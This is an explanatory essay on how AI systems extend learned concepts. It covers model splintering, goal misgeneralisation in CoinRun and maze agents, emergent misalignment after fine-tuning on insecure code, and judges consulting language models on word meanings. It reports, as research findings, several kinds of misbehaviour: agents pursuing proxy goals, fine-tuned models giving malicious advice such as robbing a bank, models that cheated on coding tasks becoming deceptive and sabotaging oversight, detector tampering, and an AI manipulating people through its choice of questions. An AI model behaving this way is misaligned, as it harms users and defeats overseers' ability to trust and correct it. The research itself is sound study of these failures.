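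The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the paper, calls breakdowns like this one "model splintering" and uses "concept extrapolation" for extending the old concept to the new situation in an acceptable way. Franklin and colleagues think every human concept outside mathematics is a label for a collection of correlated features, so any of them could split. Armstrong has also tried to state the idea mathematically.

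### From ideal gases to real ones

In Armstrong's account, a model M = {F, E, Q} has three parts. F is a set of features, each with a name and a set of possible values. For example, the possible values of "temperature" are the positive numbers. A feature can have several values or none. The technical post *Model splintering formalism* gives the example of white light, which has many frequencies and no height. E is the set of environments in which the model is valid. For Newton's mechanics, E excludes environments with speeds close to that of light. Q is a probability distribution that connects some facts with others. Q(E₁ | E₂) is the probability that the environment is in E₁, given that it is in E₂.

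The ideal gas model has four features: pressure, volume, temperature and amount. Q contains the ideal gas law, which gives any one of them from the other three. For example, one mole of any gas in a one-litre flask at 300 kelvin should have a pressure of about 24.6 atmospheres.

The van der Waals equation is more accurate because it accounts for the volume of the molecules and the attraction between them. For the same flask, it gives a pressure of about 25.2 atmospheres with helium and 22.1 with carbon dioxide. The new model thus divides the old model's single environment into many.

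Armstrong connects the models with a map q. The richer model is M∗ = {F∗, E∗, Q∗}, and q takes a new environment to the old environment that matches it. Here, q discards the information about which gas is in the flask. Every old environment must match at least one new one, but q doesn't have to be defined on all of E∗, because the richer model may include situations that the old one left out. The part of E∗ on which q is defined is E∗₀.

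We can use q to compare the two models' predictions. Let q⁻¹(E₁) be all the new environments that q takes into E₁. Then the new model's predictions, translated into the old model's terms, are

Q∗₀(E₁ | E₂) = Q∗(q⁻¹(E₁) | q⁻¹(E₂)).

M∗ is a refinement of M if these predictions are at least as good as Q's, judged by some mixture of accuracy and simplicity. This definition covers very small changes as well as scientific revolutions. In Filan's 2022 interview, *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong put these changes on a continuum, with the question of whether a repainted car is still a car at one end and a complete change in physics at the other.

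### Bleggs and rubes

Suppose a reward function R scores the environments in the old model. A refactoring of R is a reward function R∗ for the richer model that satisfies

R∗(e∗) = R(q(e∗))

for every e∗ in E∗₀. The new function must give each situation the same score as its old description had. If a situation had no old description, the equation says nothing about its score.

Armstrong illustrates the consequences with Yudkowsky's bleggs and rubes. Rubes are smooth red cubes that stay dark when the lights go out, while bleggs are furred blue eggs that glow. A human supervisor looks only at colour and scores each rube 1 and each blegg 0. The AI that learns from these scores records four features of each object, "red", "smooth", "cube" and "dark", each as 1 if present and 0 if absent.

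In the training examples, the four numbers are all 1 or all 0. A weighted sum of them therefore reproduces the supervisor's scores perfectly as long as the weights add up to 1. One of the infinitely many possibilities is

cube + 0.5 smooth + 0.5 dark − red.

For a rube this is 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 1, and for a blegg it is 0. The formula matches the supervisor's label on every training example, even though it lowers an object's score for being red. The table compares it with two simpler rules on some new objects, including the furred red egg from a talk by Armstrong, in *“Generalised” models*.

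| Object | Score by "red" | Score by "smooth" | Score by the mixed formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rube | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary blegg | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Furred, red, dark cube | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Furred, red, dark egg | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Smooth, blue, dark cube | 0 | 1 | 2 |

An AI that wanted to maximise the mixed score could double a rube's score by painting it blue. But the formula would give correct scores as long as the features occurred together. For example, an AI that could see only that an object was red would infer from Q that it was also smooth, dark and a cube, and would correctly give it a score of 1.

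Learning more does not always produce a disagreement. The AI might discover that some rubes are reddish purple and some bleggs are bluish purple. If the reddish-purple objects are smooth dark cubes and the bluish-purple ones are furred glowing eggs, every way of extending the score still gives the same answers.

A furred red cube is different because two sensible extensions of the supervisor's score, "count the red objects" and "count the smooth objects", disagree about it. Armstrong says that a refinement splinters a reward if the reward has no unique natural refactoring in the new model. On a strict reading, a single furred cube among a billion rubes and a trillion bleggs is enough to splinter the reward.

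### Why a refactoring has to be natural

Without the word "natural", every refinement would splinter every reward. Suppose the new object is an ordinary rube. The rules "count the red objects" and "count the red objects except this one" both match all the training examples, but they score the rube differently. Even if the training objects stayed where they were for a few more seconds, one could invent a rule that reversed their scores at that moment. Such rules resemble Goodman's "grue".

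To exclude them, Armstrong requires a natural refactoring to match the old reward at least approximately and to have a simple definition. He admits that these terms are loose, because someone has to decide how large an error is acceptable and how to measure simplicity. He therefore suggests treating naturalness and splintering as matters of degree. Whether a refactoring counts as natural also depends on the list of features. A rule about temperature may be simple if the list contains "temperature", but more complicated if it contains only "distance from the standard temperature". Goodman had made the same point about speakers who grew up with "grue".

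Filan raised a similar difficulty using the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions. He wants his bank balance to be high. That wish could extend to always wanting it high, or to wanting it low once the blockchain reaches a certain length. Since the blockchain gets longer almost every day, new splits like this would keep arising.

Armstrong accepted that splintering happens constantly, but said that the number of useful and acceptable extensions doesn't grow in the same way. If nothing relevant has changed and nobody has hinted at a reversal, we can ignore the second extension, as we ignore grue-like predictions in science. If Filan had announced that he planned to cash out on that date, that would be some evidence for the second extension.

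This answer is reasonable for the bank balance, but it relies on knowing what is relevant. Filan compared the length of the blockchain with a change that turned off everyone's consciousness. Each could appear in the model as a single new feature, and Armstrong agreed that we use human judgement to see that only the second matters. The formal account therefore needs some information about what people care about before it can identify the natural extensions.

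An exception can also be right. One reader of Armstrong's account imagined a factory manager who keeps a rube and a blegg in a display case for visitors. A sorting robot ought to leave them there, but "sort every rube except that one" looks like the kind of rule that naturalness should exclude. The rule becomes simple if the robot's features include "on display", so whether it seems natural depends largely on whether anybody thought to include that feature.

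Further observations can narrow the possibilities. Armstrong described to Filan a set of pictures in which one digit stands above another. A zero above a zero is labelled "zero", and a one above a one is labelled "one". People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but every curve in either digit also predicts the label. If a program then sees many unlabelled pictures of a zero above a one, the useful question is whether the label follows the top digit or the bottom one. Pictures that combined the left half of one digit with the right half of another would raise a different question. The unlabelled pictures show which features can vary separately, but not which of them the label was supposed to follow.

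### Why the search has to start from the training examples

A system can miss a split if it checks only the latest change to its model. Suppose the training set contains 100 red cubes and 100 blue eggs, and the wider world also contains 50 red eggs and 50 blue cubes. At first, the system records only colour and learns to count red objects. When it enters the wider world, the only natural way to extend what it learned is to keep counting red objects.

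Later, the system starts to record shape as well. It already has a reward that counts all 150 red objects, including the 50 red eggs, so "count the cubes" no longer fits. The only natural extension is still to count red objects, and neither change has produced a split. But if the system goes back to the training set and looks at both colour and shape, "count the red objects" and "count the cubes" both fit all 200 examples, yet they disagree about 100 objects in the wider world.

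Although refactoring is transitive (a refactoring of a refactoring is also a refactoring of the original reward), the example shows that natural refactoring is not. In the first step, the system relied on colour because it was the only feature available. It then kept using colour as if the supervisor had chosen it. The islanders who called the aeroplane an ave settled a question in much the same way, without noticing.

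Armstrong concludes that an AI should look for splits directly from a model of its training environment. This can reveal problems with features that neither the AI nor the supervisor noticed during training. In Yudkowsky's story, rubes contain palladium and bleggs contain vanadium. Suppose the AI first learns about the metals after training, and finds that many rubes in the wider world contain vanadium. It can then check the training examples, see that all the rubes contained palladium, and recognise that the supervisor's score could have been about the metal.

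### De Blanc's corridor

This problem is most extreme when an agent adopts a new theory of physics. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. An agent's ontology is the set of objects and states it uses to describe the world. De Blanc imagines an agent that has learned classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers specified in terms of the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum ontology, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects and may not appear in its description of the world at all. The agent still has the goal but no obvious way to evaluate it.

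De Blanc's remedy is to find a map φ from the new ontology to the old one. The agent's original utility function U gives a number to each old state, so U(φ(s)) gives a number to each new state s. This is the same formula as Armstrong's refactoring, with φ in place of q. The map may also give probabilities for several old states for a single new state.

De Blanc's program finds φ by searching for the pair of maps, one in each direction, that best lets each model replace the other. Translating a new state into the old ontology, predicting the result of an action there, and translating that result back should lose as little accuracy as possible. The two models should also agree about what the agent will see.

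He tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four squares. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that there are five squares. In the best of ten runs, the map matched each end with the same end of the old corridor, the second square with the old second, and the fourth with the old third. It divided the middle square almost equally between the old second and third. The agent's new goal was therefore to stand at the right end of the five-square corridor, which agrees with most people's intuition.

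The method works less well for some other goals. Suppose the agent had wanted to stand on the second square from the left. In a corridor with four squares, that is also the third from the right, but with five squares the two descriptions refer to different squares, which would be a split under Armstrong's definition. De Blanc's map would give the second square a value of 1 and the middle square about 0.5. The agent would have a usable goal, but nothing in the calculation would show that the old goal had two readings.

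De Blanc described his method as ad hoc and said it would take too much computation for large ontologies. He also suggested another approach in which programmers give utilities to only some of the states in a single model and the agent generalises to the rest. This second approach is much closer to the problem of bleggs and rubes.

An agent could avoid ontological crises if its goal mentioned only its own sensor readings, because it can keep the same sensors when it changes its model of physics. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about the world outside it, and the readings are only a proxy. Franklin and colleagues describe an AI that has to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, as measured by a network of detectors. If it tampers with the detectors, its goal is still well defined, but it can meet that goal without reducing carbon dioxide.

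### Features, models and values

Armstrong applies the term "splintering" to features, models and rewards. To decide whether a feature splinters, he imagines a reward that equals 1 when the feature is present and 0 when it is absent, and asks whether that reward splinters. A model splinters if at least one of its features does. Value splintering, or reward splintering, is splintering that affects a goal.

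A feature can split without affecting the goal. *Reward splintering for AI design* describes an AI that gets a reward of 1 when people click "I'm happy with that interaction" and 0 when they click that they are disappointed. The AI later detects that the people who click "happy" also smile. The reward might now depend on clicks, smiles or some mixture, but this doesn't affect the AI's choices, since anything that increases one also increases the other.

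The goal splits into incompatible readings when the AI meets people who smile but leave before answering, or who are bored and click at random. An AI can also cause a split by its own actions. For example, an AI that enforces the law might become powerful enough to influence what the law says, which nobody needed to consider during its training.

The post proposes a measure of how far a reward has split. Let R be the reward on the labelled examples and r a possible reading of it. The fit of r is

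f(r) = exp(−d(r, R) − c(r)),

where d(r, R) is the difference between r and R on those examples and c(r) is the complexity of r. A reading therefore has a better fit if it is simple and matches the examples. If m(r) is the highest value the AI could expect if it pursued r alone, the amount of splintering is

∑ f(r)m(r) − m(∑ f(r)r).

The first term measures how well the AI could do by pursuing each reading separately, and the second measures how well it could do by pursuing their weighted mixture. Suppose two readings each have a fit of 0.5, and the AI could achieve a value of 1 on either. If one plan fully satisfies both, the mixture also has a value of 1 and the measure is zero. If every plan that satisfies one reading scores zero on the other, the mixture has a value of only 0.5 and the measure is 0.5. Two readings can therefore differ without causing a problem, as clicks and smiles did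 at first. The measure also depends on how someone chooses to calculate complexity.

Splitting a concept matters more when the concept defines a goal than when it only describes something. A psychologist might decide that "happiness" works better as two terms, one for people with ordinary memories and another for people with anterograde amnesia, who can't form new ones. If an AI with the goal of increasing happiness splits the concept the same way, its goal may no longer cover people with amnesia, and it may sacrifice their happiness to other goals.

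Concepts also differ in how many successors they have. Armstrong told Filan that "temperature" has at least two, the physicist's quantity and the feeling of being hot or cold, while the ancient Greek elements of air and fire have no real successor in modern physics. Filan replied that he still talks about air and fire and that people mostly agree about which everyday things are which. Armstrong also said there was really only one way to extend energy and inertial mass to relativity. That is hard to reconcile with Field's account of mass, and *Model splintering formalism* lists inertial mass as a feature that splinters.

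### Can a concept split if the system hasn't changed?

One reader objected that Armstrong had conflated moving off-distribution with splintering. A program trained only on pictures of black cats and white dogs might learn to tell them apart by colour. If someone then shows it white cats and black dogs, it is off-distribution and makes mistakes, but it has not refined its model, since it still uses the same features and probabilities. The reader thought that new inputs can move a system off-distribution, whereas splintering occurs when the system revises its own model.

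Engineers might prevent the first event by controlling the program's surroundings or adding an alarm for unfamiliar pictures, and the second by restricting how the program can revise its own features. Many machine-learning systems never change their set of features, because training changes only the predictions they make from those features.

Armstrong asked why the two needed separating, since lessons about one might apply to the other. The reader agreed that once something had gone wrong, the options, such as switching the system off, might be much the same. Armstrong replied that he was most interested in what an AI could do for itself when it suspected it was off-distribution.

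His definitions do cover the cats and dogs, because a refinement can keep the same features and only add environments. "Black" and "cat" are both natural readings of the label in the training pictures, but they disagree in the larger set. An observer could describe the split this way, but the program can go from the training pictures to the larger set without representing the change. The reader was therefore right that a concept can split without anything happening inside the system.

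Armstrong lists several weaknesses in a later version of the mathematics, including that features don't fit well into the formalism and that changes from one model to another are still not easy to understand. He told Filan that he wanted one framework that could express any change of ontology, but was not sure it would be useful except as a tool for thinking. It is easy to build toy examples in which extending a concept succeeds and others in which it fails, so he thought that experiments would be needed to show which are more like the real world.

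### Missing detail or no answer yet

Armstrong distinguishes preferences that people have but haven't expressed in enough detail from preferences that are fundamentally underdefined. If someone asks a robot to put one Lego block on top of another and the robot turns the block upside down instead, more feedback can supply the missing detail.

In his talk, Armstrong gives the example of a Croatian who was a communist and a Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s. He could have had strong preferences about his country's future, but he didn't have to choose between Croatia, communism and Yugoslavia until Croatia declared independence in 1991. Armstrong thinks that asking for feedback isn't enough in an undetermined case like this, and that the AI also needs some way to resolve the ambiguity.

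The formal definition of splintering does not distinguish these cases, because both appear as several natural refactorings that disagree. Suppose the AI finds a furred red cube. If the factory needs palladium, the owner can tell the AI to classify the cube by its metal, and that is clearly the right answer. If the owner has never had any purpose beyond separating the two familiar kinds of object, there may be no right answer. The four features, the training scores and the conflicting rules are the same in both situations, so the AI would have to learn something about the owner to tell them apart.

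Asking her may even create the preference that the AI is trying to discover. *Reward splintering for AI design* considers an AI that can choose between two questions and predict that they would lead people to endorse very different rewards. By choosing the question, it would in effect choose its own reward and get people to approve it. The post suggests giving the AI examples of manipulative and honest questions, but says this would probably fail eventually if the AI became able to predict and influence people's judgements of which questions are manipulative.

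Armstrong does not think that human values have a true essence for an AI to find, so, as he told Filan, no theory guarantees that extending them will succeed or that it must fail. His favourite historical success is the extension of "all men are created equal" to votes for women. The people who wrote those words did not intend that result, but he sees a fairly straight line between them. Anyone who calls this a success is judging the old concept by the newer one, although that doesn't make the judgement wrong.

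He takes a similar view of happiness. Today's happy people have continuous experience and a sense of identity, and he thinks there is no answer yet to whether a being without them could be happy. Other cases are much easier, and he says a statue of a happy person should not count.

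## What do trained systems do when their training data fit more than one reading?

Armstrong thought that researchers would have to run experiments to find out how well systems extend concepts. Researchers can make the training data ambiguous on purpose by choosing two goals that call for the same behaviour throughout training. They then put the trained system in a situation where the goals conflict.

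### A coin at the end of every level

The best-known experiment of this kind used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2022) trained a program, called an agent, to choose the character's moves on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In all these levels the coin was at the far right, next to a wall, so an agent that only headed for the right-hand end would have scored the same as one that was after the coin.

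The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent could still get through the levels, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent in a new environment competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. They distinguish it from capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. A competent agent with the wrong goal can do more damage, because it still has the skills to bring about bad outcomes. Correcting the reward function would not have helped, because it already rewarded only the coin.

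When the researchers put the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agents missed it much less often in the test, and a larger share of such levels reduced the failure further. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with the coin placed at random within the rightmost 20 per cent of each training level. The resulting agents collected coins anywhere in the level, including parts where they had never seen one. They needed only enough training levels in which reaching the coin was different from reaching the end.

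Shah and colleagues also tested the original agent with an invisible coin. Its score was nearly the same as with a visible one, which suggests that it collected coins mostly by running into them on its way to the wall.

### When a few counterexamples are not enough

Two per cent would not have been enough in every game. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to guide a mouse through mazes to cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner, and varied the size of that region. The agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though going to the corner no longer always led to the cheese.

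Shah and colleagues found something similar in a game with apples, monsters and shields. The agent gains a point for each apple and loses one when a monster catches it. A shield earns nothing, but it destroys the next monster that touches the agent. In short games of 25 steps, monsters are almost always around, so collecting shields makes sense. After training on these short games, the agent played games of 200 steps. It often destroyed all the monsters and then went on collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples.

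During training, this agent had sometimes scored points for apples but never for shields, so strictly speaking its training data did distinguish the two readings. But an agent that always sought shields would have done well enough in the short games for training to leave that tendency in place. Agents trained on games of 100 steps, which included periods without monsters, behaved as intended.

### One agent with two wrong goals

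The CoinRun agent may have learned to go right, or it may have learned to head for the wall, where the coin had always been. To find out, Langosco and colleagues examined the agent's two parts, an actor that chooses the moves and a critic that estimates how many points are still to come. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was present made no noticeable difference.

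The researchers then let the character pass through the end wall. In the example they show, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so an actor with the same goal should have stopped there or come back. Instead, the actor kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall. The actor had apparently learned to move right, and the critic to value being at the wall. Both readings fitted the training levels, but neither was the intended one.

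A system can also learn to pursue a means instead of the goal. In another of their games, the agent earned points only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that collected every key scored well. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to gather all the keys before opening the last chests, even though half of the keys were useless.

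### How to tell a wrong goal from incompetence

To call a failure goal misgeneralisation, researchers need some evidence that the agent is pursuing a goal at all. Langosco and colleagues' formal definition compares two explanations of its behaviour. Let τ be a trajectory, meaning the sequence of situations and actions in one run. If the agent is pursuing some goal, the probability of τ is

p_agt(τ) = ∑ p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R),

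where the sum is over possible reward functions R and η_agt(R) is the probability of each one before anyone sees the agent act. A similar sum, p_dev(τ), gives the probability of τ if the agent is a mere device that follows some fixed policy without aiming at anything. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralisation if its reward in the new environment is low and p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average.

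The researchers tested the definition on paths they had generated themselves on a 20-by-20 grid. The calculation gave a probability above 0.999 of being goal-directed for paths that led efficiently to where the goal had been in training, and about 0.07 for paths that wandered at random after an unfamiliar start. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, and it is hard to decide beforehand how probable each possible goal is.

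A simpler check is to score the agent on the wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that agents that scored badly on levels where the true goal and a proxy goal required different behavior could still score well on the proxy, although no agent had received any reward for it. Their low scores are therefore unlikely to be due to incompetence.

Shah and colleagues use a broader definition, which also covers systems that do not learn from rewards. The system must be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little further training or a better prompt would get it to do the task. It must also fail at the task and behave as though it had some other goal. The definition does not require the system to want anything or to contain a representation of its goal.

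Researchers gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt containing ten worked examples. In each, the model asked the user for two unknown values before evaluating an expression such as *j* + *o* − 6. Given a new expression with one or three unknowns, Gopher asked for the right number of values. But given 6 + 2, it asked, "What's 6?" The ten examples fitted both "ask for whatever you don't know" and "ask at least one question before answering".

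### A theorem about ambiguous training

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved a general result about training environments like CoinRun's. Let U be the goal that training rewards, U′ another goal, and S the set of situations available for training. The environment is ambiguous between U and U′ if exactly the same policies are best for both goals in every situation in S. U′ diverges substantially from U if, in some possible situation, every policy that is best for U′ is very bad for U.

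Their lemma concerns a training procedure that may produce any agent whose behaviour is best for U throughout S. If the environment is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent U′, the procedure may produce an agent that pursues U′ in new situations.

The proof uses an agent that always does what is best for U′. Because of the ambiguity, everything it does in training is also best for U, so it is one of the agents that the procedure may produce. But in the situation where the two goals diverge, it does very badly as measured by U.

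The proof is short because the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption about the procedure. Friedl and colleagues call a procedure indifferent between two agents if, for all its developers know, it may produce either. Such a procedure can still be much more likely to produce one of them, for example because it favours simple features. The lemma shows that good behaviour in training does not guarantee the right goal, but it doesn't show how likely the wrong one is. In CoinRun, training happened to favour the wrong goal, but it might favour the right one in another game.

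The definition of ambiguity is also strict. Moving the coin in 2 per cent of levels is enough to end the ambiguity, because an agent that ignores the coin no longer does as well as it could. The lemma then no longer applies, but an agent may still keep the wrong goal, as the results with cheese in the enlarged region show.

Friedl and colleagues are mainly concerned with honesty. Suppose engineers train a system to say whether computer code is correct, using the verdicts of a human reviewer who makes no mistakes on the training examples. The system could learn to report whether the code is correct, or to predict what the reviewer would say. These would give different answers when the code contains an error too subtle for the reviewer to find. If the reviewer had made predictable mistakes during training, the problem would be worse, because a system would have to copy them to get the highest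 score. The same ambiguity presumably affects a word like "harmful". A system could learn to judge whether an action is harmful, or to predict whether the people labelling its examples would call it harmful.

### From insecure code to a bad character

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. Afterwards, the model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

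The training answers fit both a narrow reading, "write insecure code when someone asks for code", and a broad one, "be a malicious assistant". The difference shows only when someone asks the model about a subject other than code.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect and found it in many other subjects. They had GPT-4o generate questions about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other topics, along with correct and incorrect answers. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set and tested them on 44 other questions. Every set of incorrect answers made the model broadly misaligned, while the correct sets did not. One copy trained on bad advice about cars, when asked for ways to make money quickly, suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than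 absurd ones.

Models did not always adopt the broad reading. When Wang and colleagues trained models on answers written by people, they found broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model was somewhat incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Models that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious.

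### Why the broad reading is easier to learn

One explanation is that the model already has a concept of a bad character before fine-tuning begins. Wang and colleagues found some support for this when they trained another model, o3-mini, by trial and error. They rewarded wrong answers in a narrow subject, and o3-mini also became misaligned elsewhere. Each reward was only a single number, whereas detailed example answers might carry traces of the character who seems to have written them. The researchers concluded that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

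They also looked for such a representation directly, using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal numbers down into many features that researchers can try to interpret. One feature appeared to stand for a toxic character. Strengthening it in the ordinary GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and weakening it in the misaligned copies improved their behavior.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar features in four models whose settings are public. Strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time. The researchers then searched a million web pages from a pretraining collection for text that activated these features, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. If fine-tuning strengthens something the model learned from such stories, the model does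 not need to learn the broad reading from 6,000 pieces of code.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Soligo and colleagues, who found that models reach the general solution much more easily than the narrow one, judging by its efficiency and stability. Zhang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model to give risky financial advice and tried to steer it towards a narrower solution by varying how the size of the training steps changed over time. No run matched the training answers equally well while behaving clearly better on other subjects. The experiment used one model and one dataset, so a narrow solution may still exist that these methods failed to reach.

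Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on chemistry answers from a public question-and-answer site. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment than the most upvoted ones, but both caused some. Some of the misalignment may therefore occur because further training overwrites a model's earlier safety training, rather than because the model learns something about bad characters.

### How broad is the broad reading?

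Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea that the model takes on a general evil character. They fine-tuned models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sporting advice, in 12 combinations, and tested them on 822 prompts from real users. They measured how far each prompt's representation in the original model was from the average representation of the training prompts. Another model scored the fine-tuned models' answers for evilness from 0 to 100.

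Prompts close to the training data drew the most harmful answers. The average rank correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73, where −1 would mean that evilness always fell as distance grew. Distance probably predicts the answer to a single prompt less well, because the researchers averaged the scores in groups of up to 20 prompts and reported each network's best-performing layer. Zhang and colleagues found similar evidence, with the original model's representations of their test questions explaining between 20 and 50 per cent of the variation in later scores.

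The format of the training examples also affected the rate of misaligned answers. When Li and colleagues rewrote datasets in another format, for instance by turning medical advice into code-completion tasks with the same content, the rate fell by 52.5 per cent on average.

In another test, they looked for the direction in a model's internal numbers associated with misaligned answers. A copy of the model fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5 per cent of the time. Removing the direction found in that copy reduced the rate to 1.3 per cent, but removing the direction found in a copy trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3 per cent. That increase would be strange if both copies had simply acquired the same bad character.

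Li and colleagues' direct comparison with an evil character is less convincing. They instructed four ordinary models to be evil and found an average correlation with distance of −0.08, compared with −0.75 for the fine-tuned models. However, the correlations for the four instructed models ranged from −0.66 to +0.69, and for one of them, Olmo, the evil instruction and the fine-tuning gave almost the same correlation. The two explanations may also be compatible, since fine-tuning could strengthen a character learned in pretraining, but mainly on prompts that resemble the fine-tuning examples.

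Superficial properties of the data can also mislead researchers about how lasting a change in a model's behavior is. Wang and colleagues found that about 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reported that a few good examples seemed to remove misalignment almost at once, but found that this effect depended largely on the length of the answers. After evening out the lengths, the researchers could repeatedly make the same models misaligned and then well behaved again.

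### A yellow gem or a red line

In most of these experiments, the researchers already knew the right answer. The coin was still worth 10 points after they moved it, and nobody would take a set of flawed programs as a request for advice on robbing banks. The systems failed to follow unstated intentions. Shah and colleagues say they designed many of their examples to produce a failure, so the examples are weak evidence of how often systems fail in ordinary use.

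The formal definitions also depend on a known answer. Langosco and colleagues' definition requires a low reward in the new environment, and Friedl and colleagues' definition requires U to assign a value to what the agent does there. In an undetermined case, nobody has yet decided what the reward should be, so we can't use either definition to classify the agent's behaviour as a mistake.

One maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues comes close to such a case. They rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then gave it mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line but no yellow line. The agent went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, not counting those in which it got stuck or had to cross the line to reach the gem. Scimeca and colleagues' networks had shown a similar preference for colour over shape.

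The training reward does not settle whether the agent should have chosen the gem or the line. Langosco and colleagues say this is goal misgeneralisation if the agent is supposed to collect lines and not gems. If its designers decided that they had wanted yellow things, the agent would have been right 89 per cent of the time.

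## How consistently do language models apply open-textured words?

Researchers could find out what goal the maze agent had learned only by watching where it went, but anyone can ask a language model whether a word applies to a new case. An American judge did so in 2024, and lawyers have argued since then about how much weight such answers deserve.

### Is a trampoline landscaping?

In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.* (2024), the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit had to decide whether an insurer owed James Snell anything after a child was hurt on an in-ground trampoline he had installed with a retaining wall and a decorative wooden cap. The two sides argued over whether this work was "landscaping", a word that Snell's policy used but did not define.

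Judge Kevin Newsom, who thinks courts should give words their ordinary meaning, couldn't settle what "landscaping" means by looking in dictionaries. Requiring it to be natural would exclude walkways and accent lights, and requiring it to improve an area's appearance would exclude regrading a yard to keep water out of the basement, which Newsom had once done himself and considered landscaping. Photographs of the trampoline gave him a feeling that it did not qualify, but he couldn't explain why.

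One of his clerks then asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". Its definition covered changes for "aesthetic or practical purposes" and mentioned paths, fences and water features. When they asked about an in-ground trampoline, ChatGPT answered that installing one "can be considered a part of landscaping".

Snell lost regardless of what "landscaping" meant, because his insurance application had denied any work on playground equipment and Alabama law made the application part of the policy. Newsom still wrote a separate opinion suggesting that judges consider consulting language models. He reasoned that the models learn from an enormous range of writing, from novels to gossip magazines, and can therefore predict how ordinary people use words.

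He returned to the idea that September in *United States v. Deleon*, a case about whether someone who threatens a person with a gun has "physically restrained" them. According to Greenberg Traurig's *‘Sequel’ Concurrence on AI Use in Legal Interpretation* (2024), he put the same query to the models several times to see how much their answers changed, and again recommended using them alongside other tools. Colorado Lawyer's *The Plain and Ordinary Meaning of Insurance Contracts* (2026) examines whether courts can use language models to interpret insurance policies.

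### Nine wordings of one question

Newsom's argument works only if a model gives roughly the answer ordinary speakers would give, and keeps to it when someone rephrases the question. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested both conditions on 138 short insurance disputes. One of the researchers, Brandon Waldon, had worked on an earlier study that had more than 1,300 native English speakers judge these disputes, with about 30 people per dispute.

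In one dispute, a driver's policy covers car accessories while they are in the car, and an accident damages his satellite navigation system. The plainest wording was a yes-or-no question about whether he was covered, given how ordinary speakers would understand "accessory". Eight other wordings changed the form of the question, for instance by putting "no" before "yes", asking whether he was *not* covered, or asking whether the model agreed with a statement that he was covered.

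A model reached the same verdict under all nine wordings in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of 15 models and 138 disputes. Even with the plainest wording, six models each gave the same verdict for at least 127 of the 138 disputes, so they hardly responded to the facts. Changing "do you agree that he is covered" to "do you agree that he is not covered" shifted the share of verdicts for coverage by 44 and 46 percentage points in two versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

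GPT-4 was more consistent than these totals suggest. In 125 of the disputes, at least seven of its nine verdicts agreed. Some of the wordings were convoluted, and people also struggle with questions like "do you disagree that he is not covered?" But after the researchers excluded the four wordings that most often produced a verdict that differed from the rest, the verdicts from the other five were still unanimous only a third of the time.

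GPT-4 also came closest to matching people. With the plainest wording, the strength of its preference for a verdict explained 60 per cent of the variation in how many people chose it. When the researchers used the human answers to set the best cut-off for turning this preference into a yes or no, the result matched the majority in 83 per cent of disputes. Always answering "covered" would have matched it in 61 per cent. In one of the worst mismatches, a sculptor fills a bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint damages her walls. Her policy covers a sudden "flow of water from an internal source". GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage, but only 17 per cent of people thought the damage was covered.

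These models are now several generations old. The researchers mostly chose models with little training beyond predicting text and following instructions, because Newsom's argument rests on the text that models learn from. Larger models matched people better, so current ones may well do better. Purushothama and colleagues also describe a test by the legal scholar Jonathan Choi that used fewer cases but far more wordings. He generated 2,000 paraphrases of each of five scenarios and found that the answers depended considerably on the phrasing, whichever model or training method he used.

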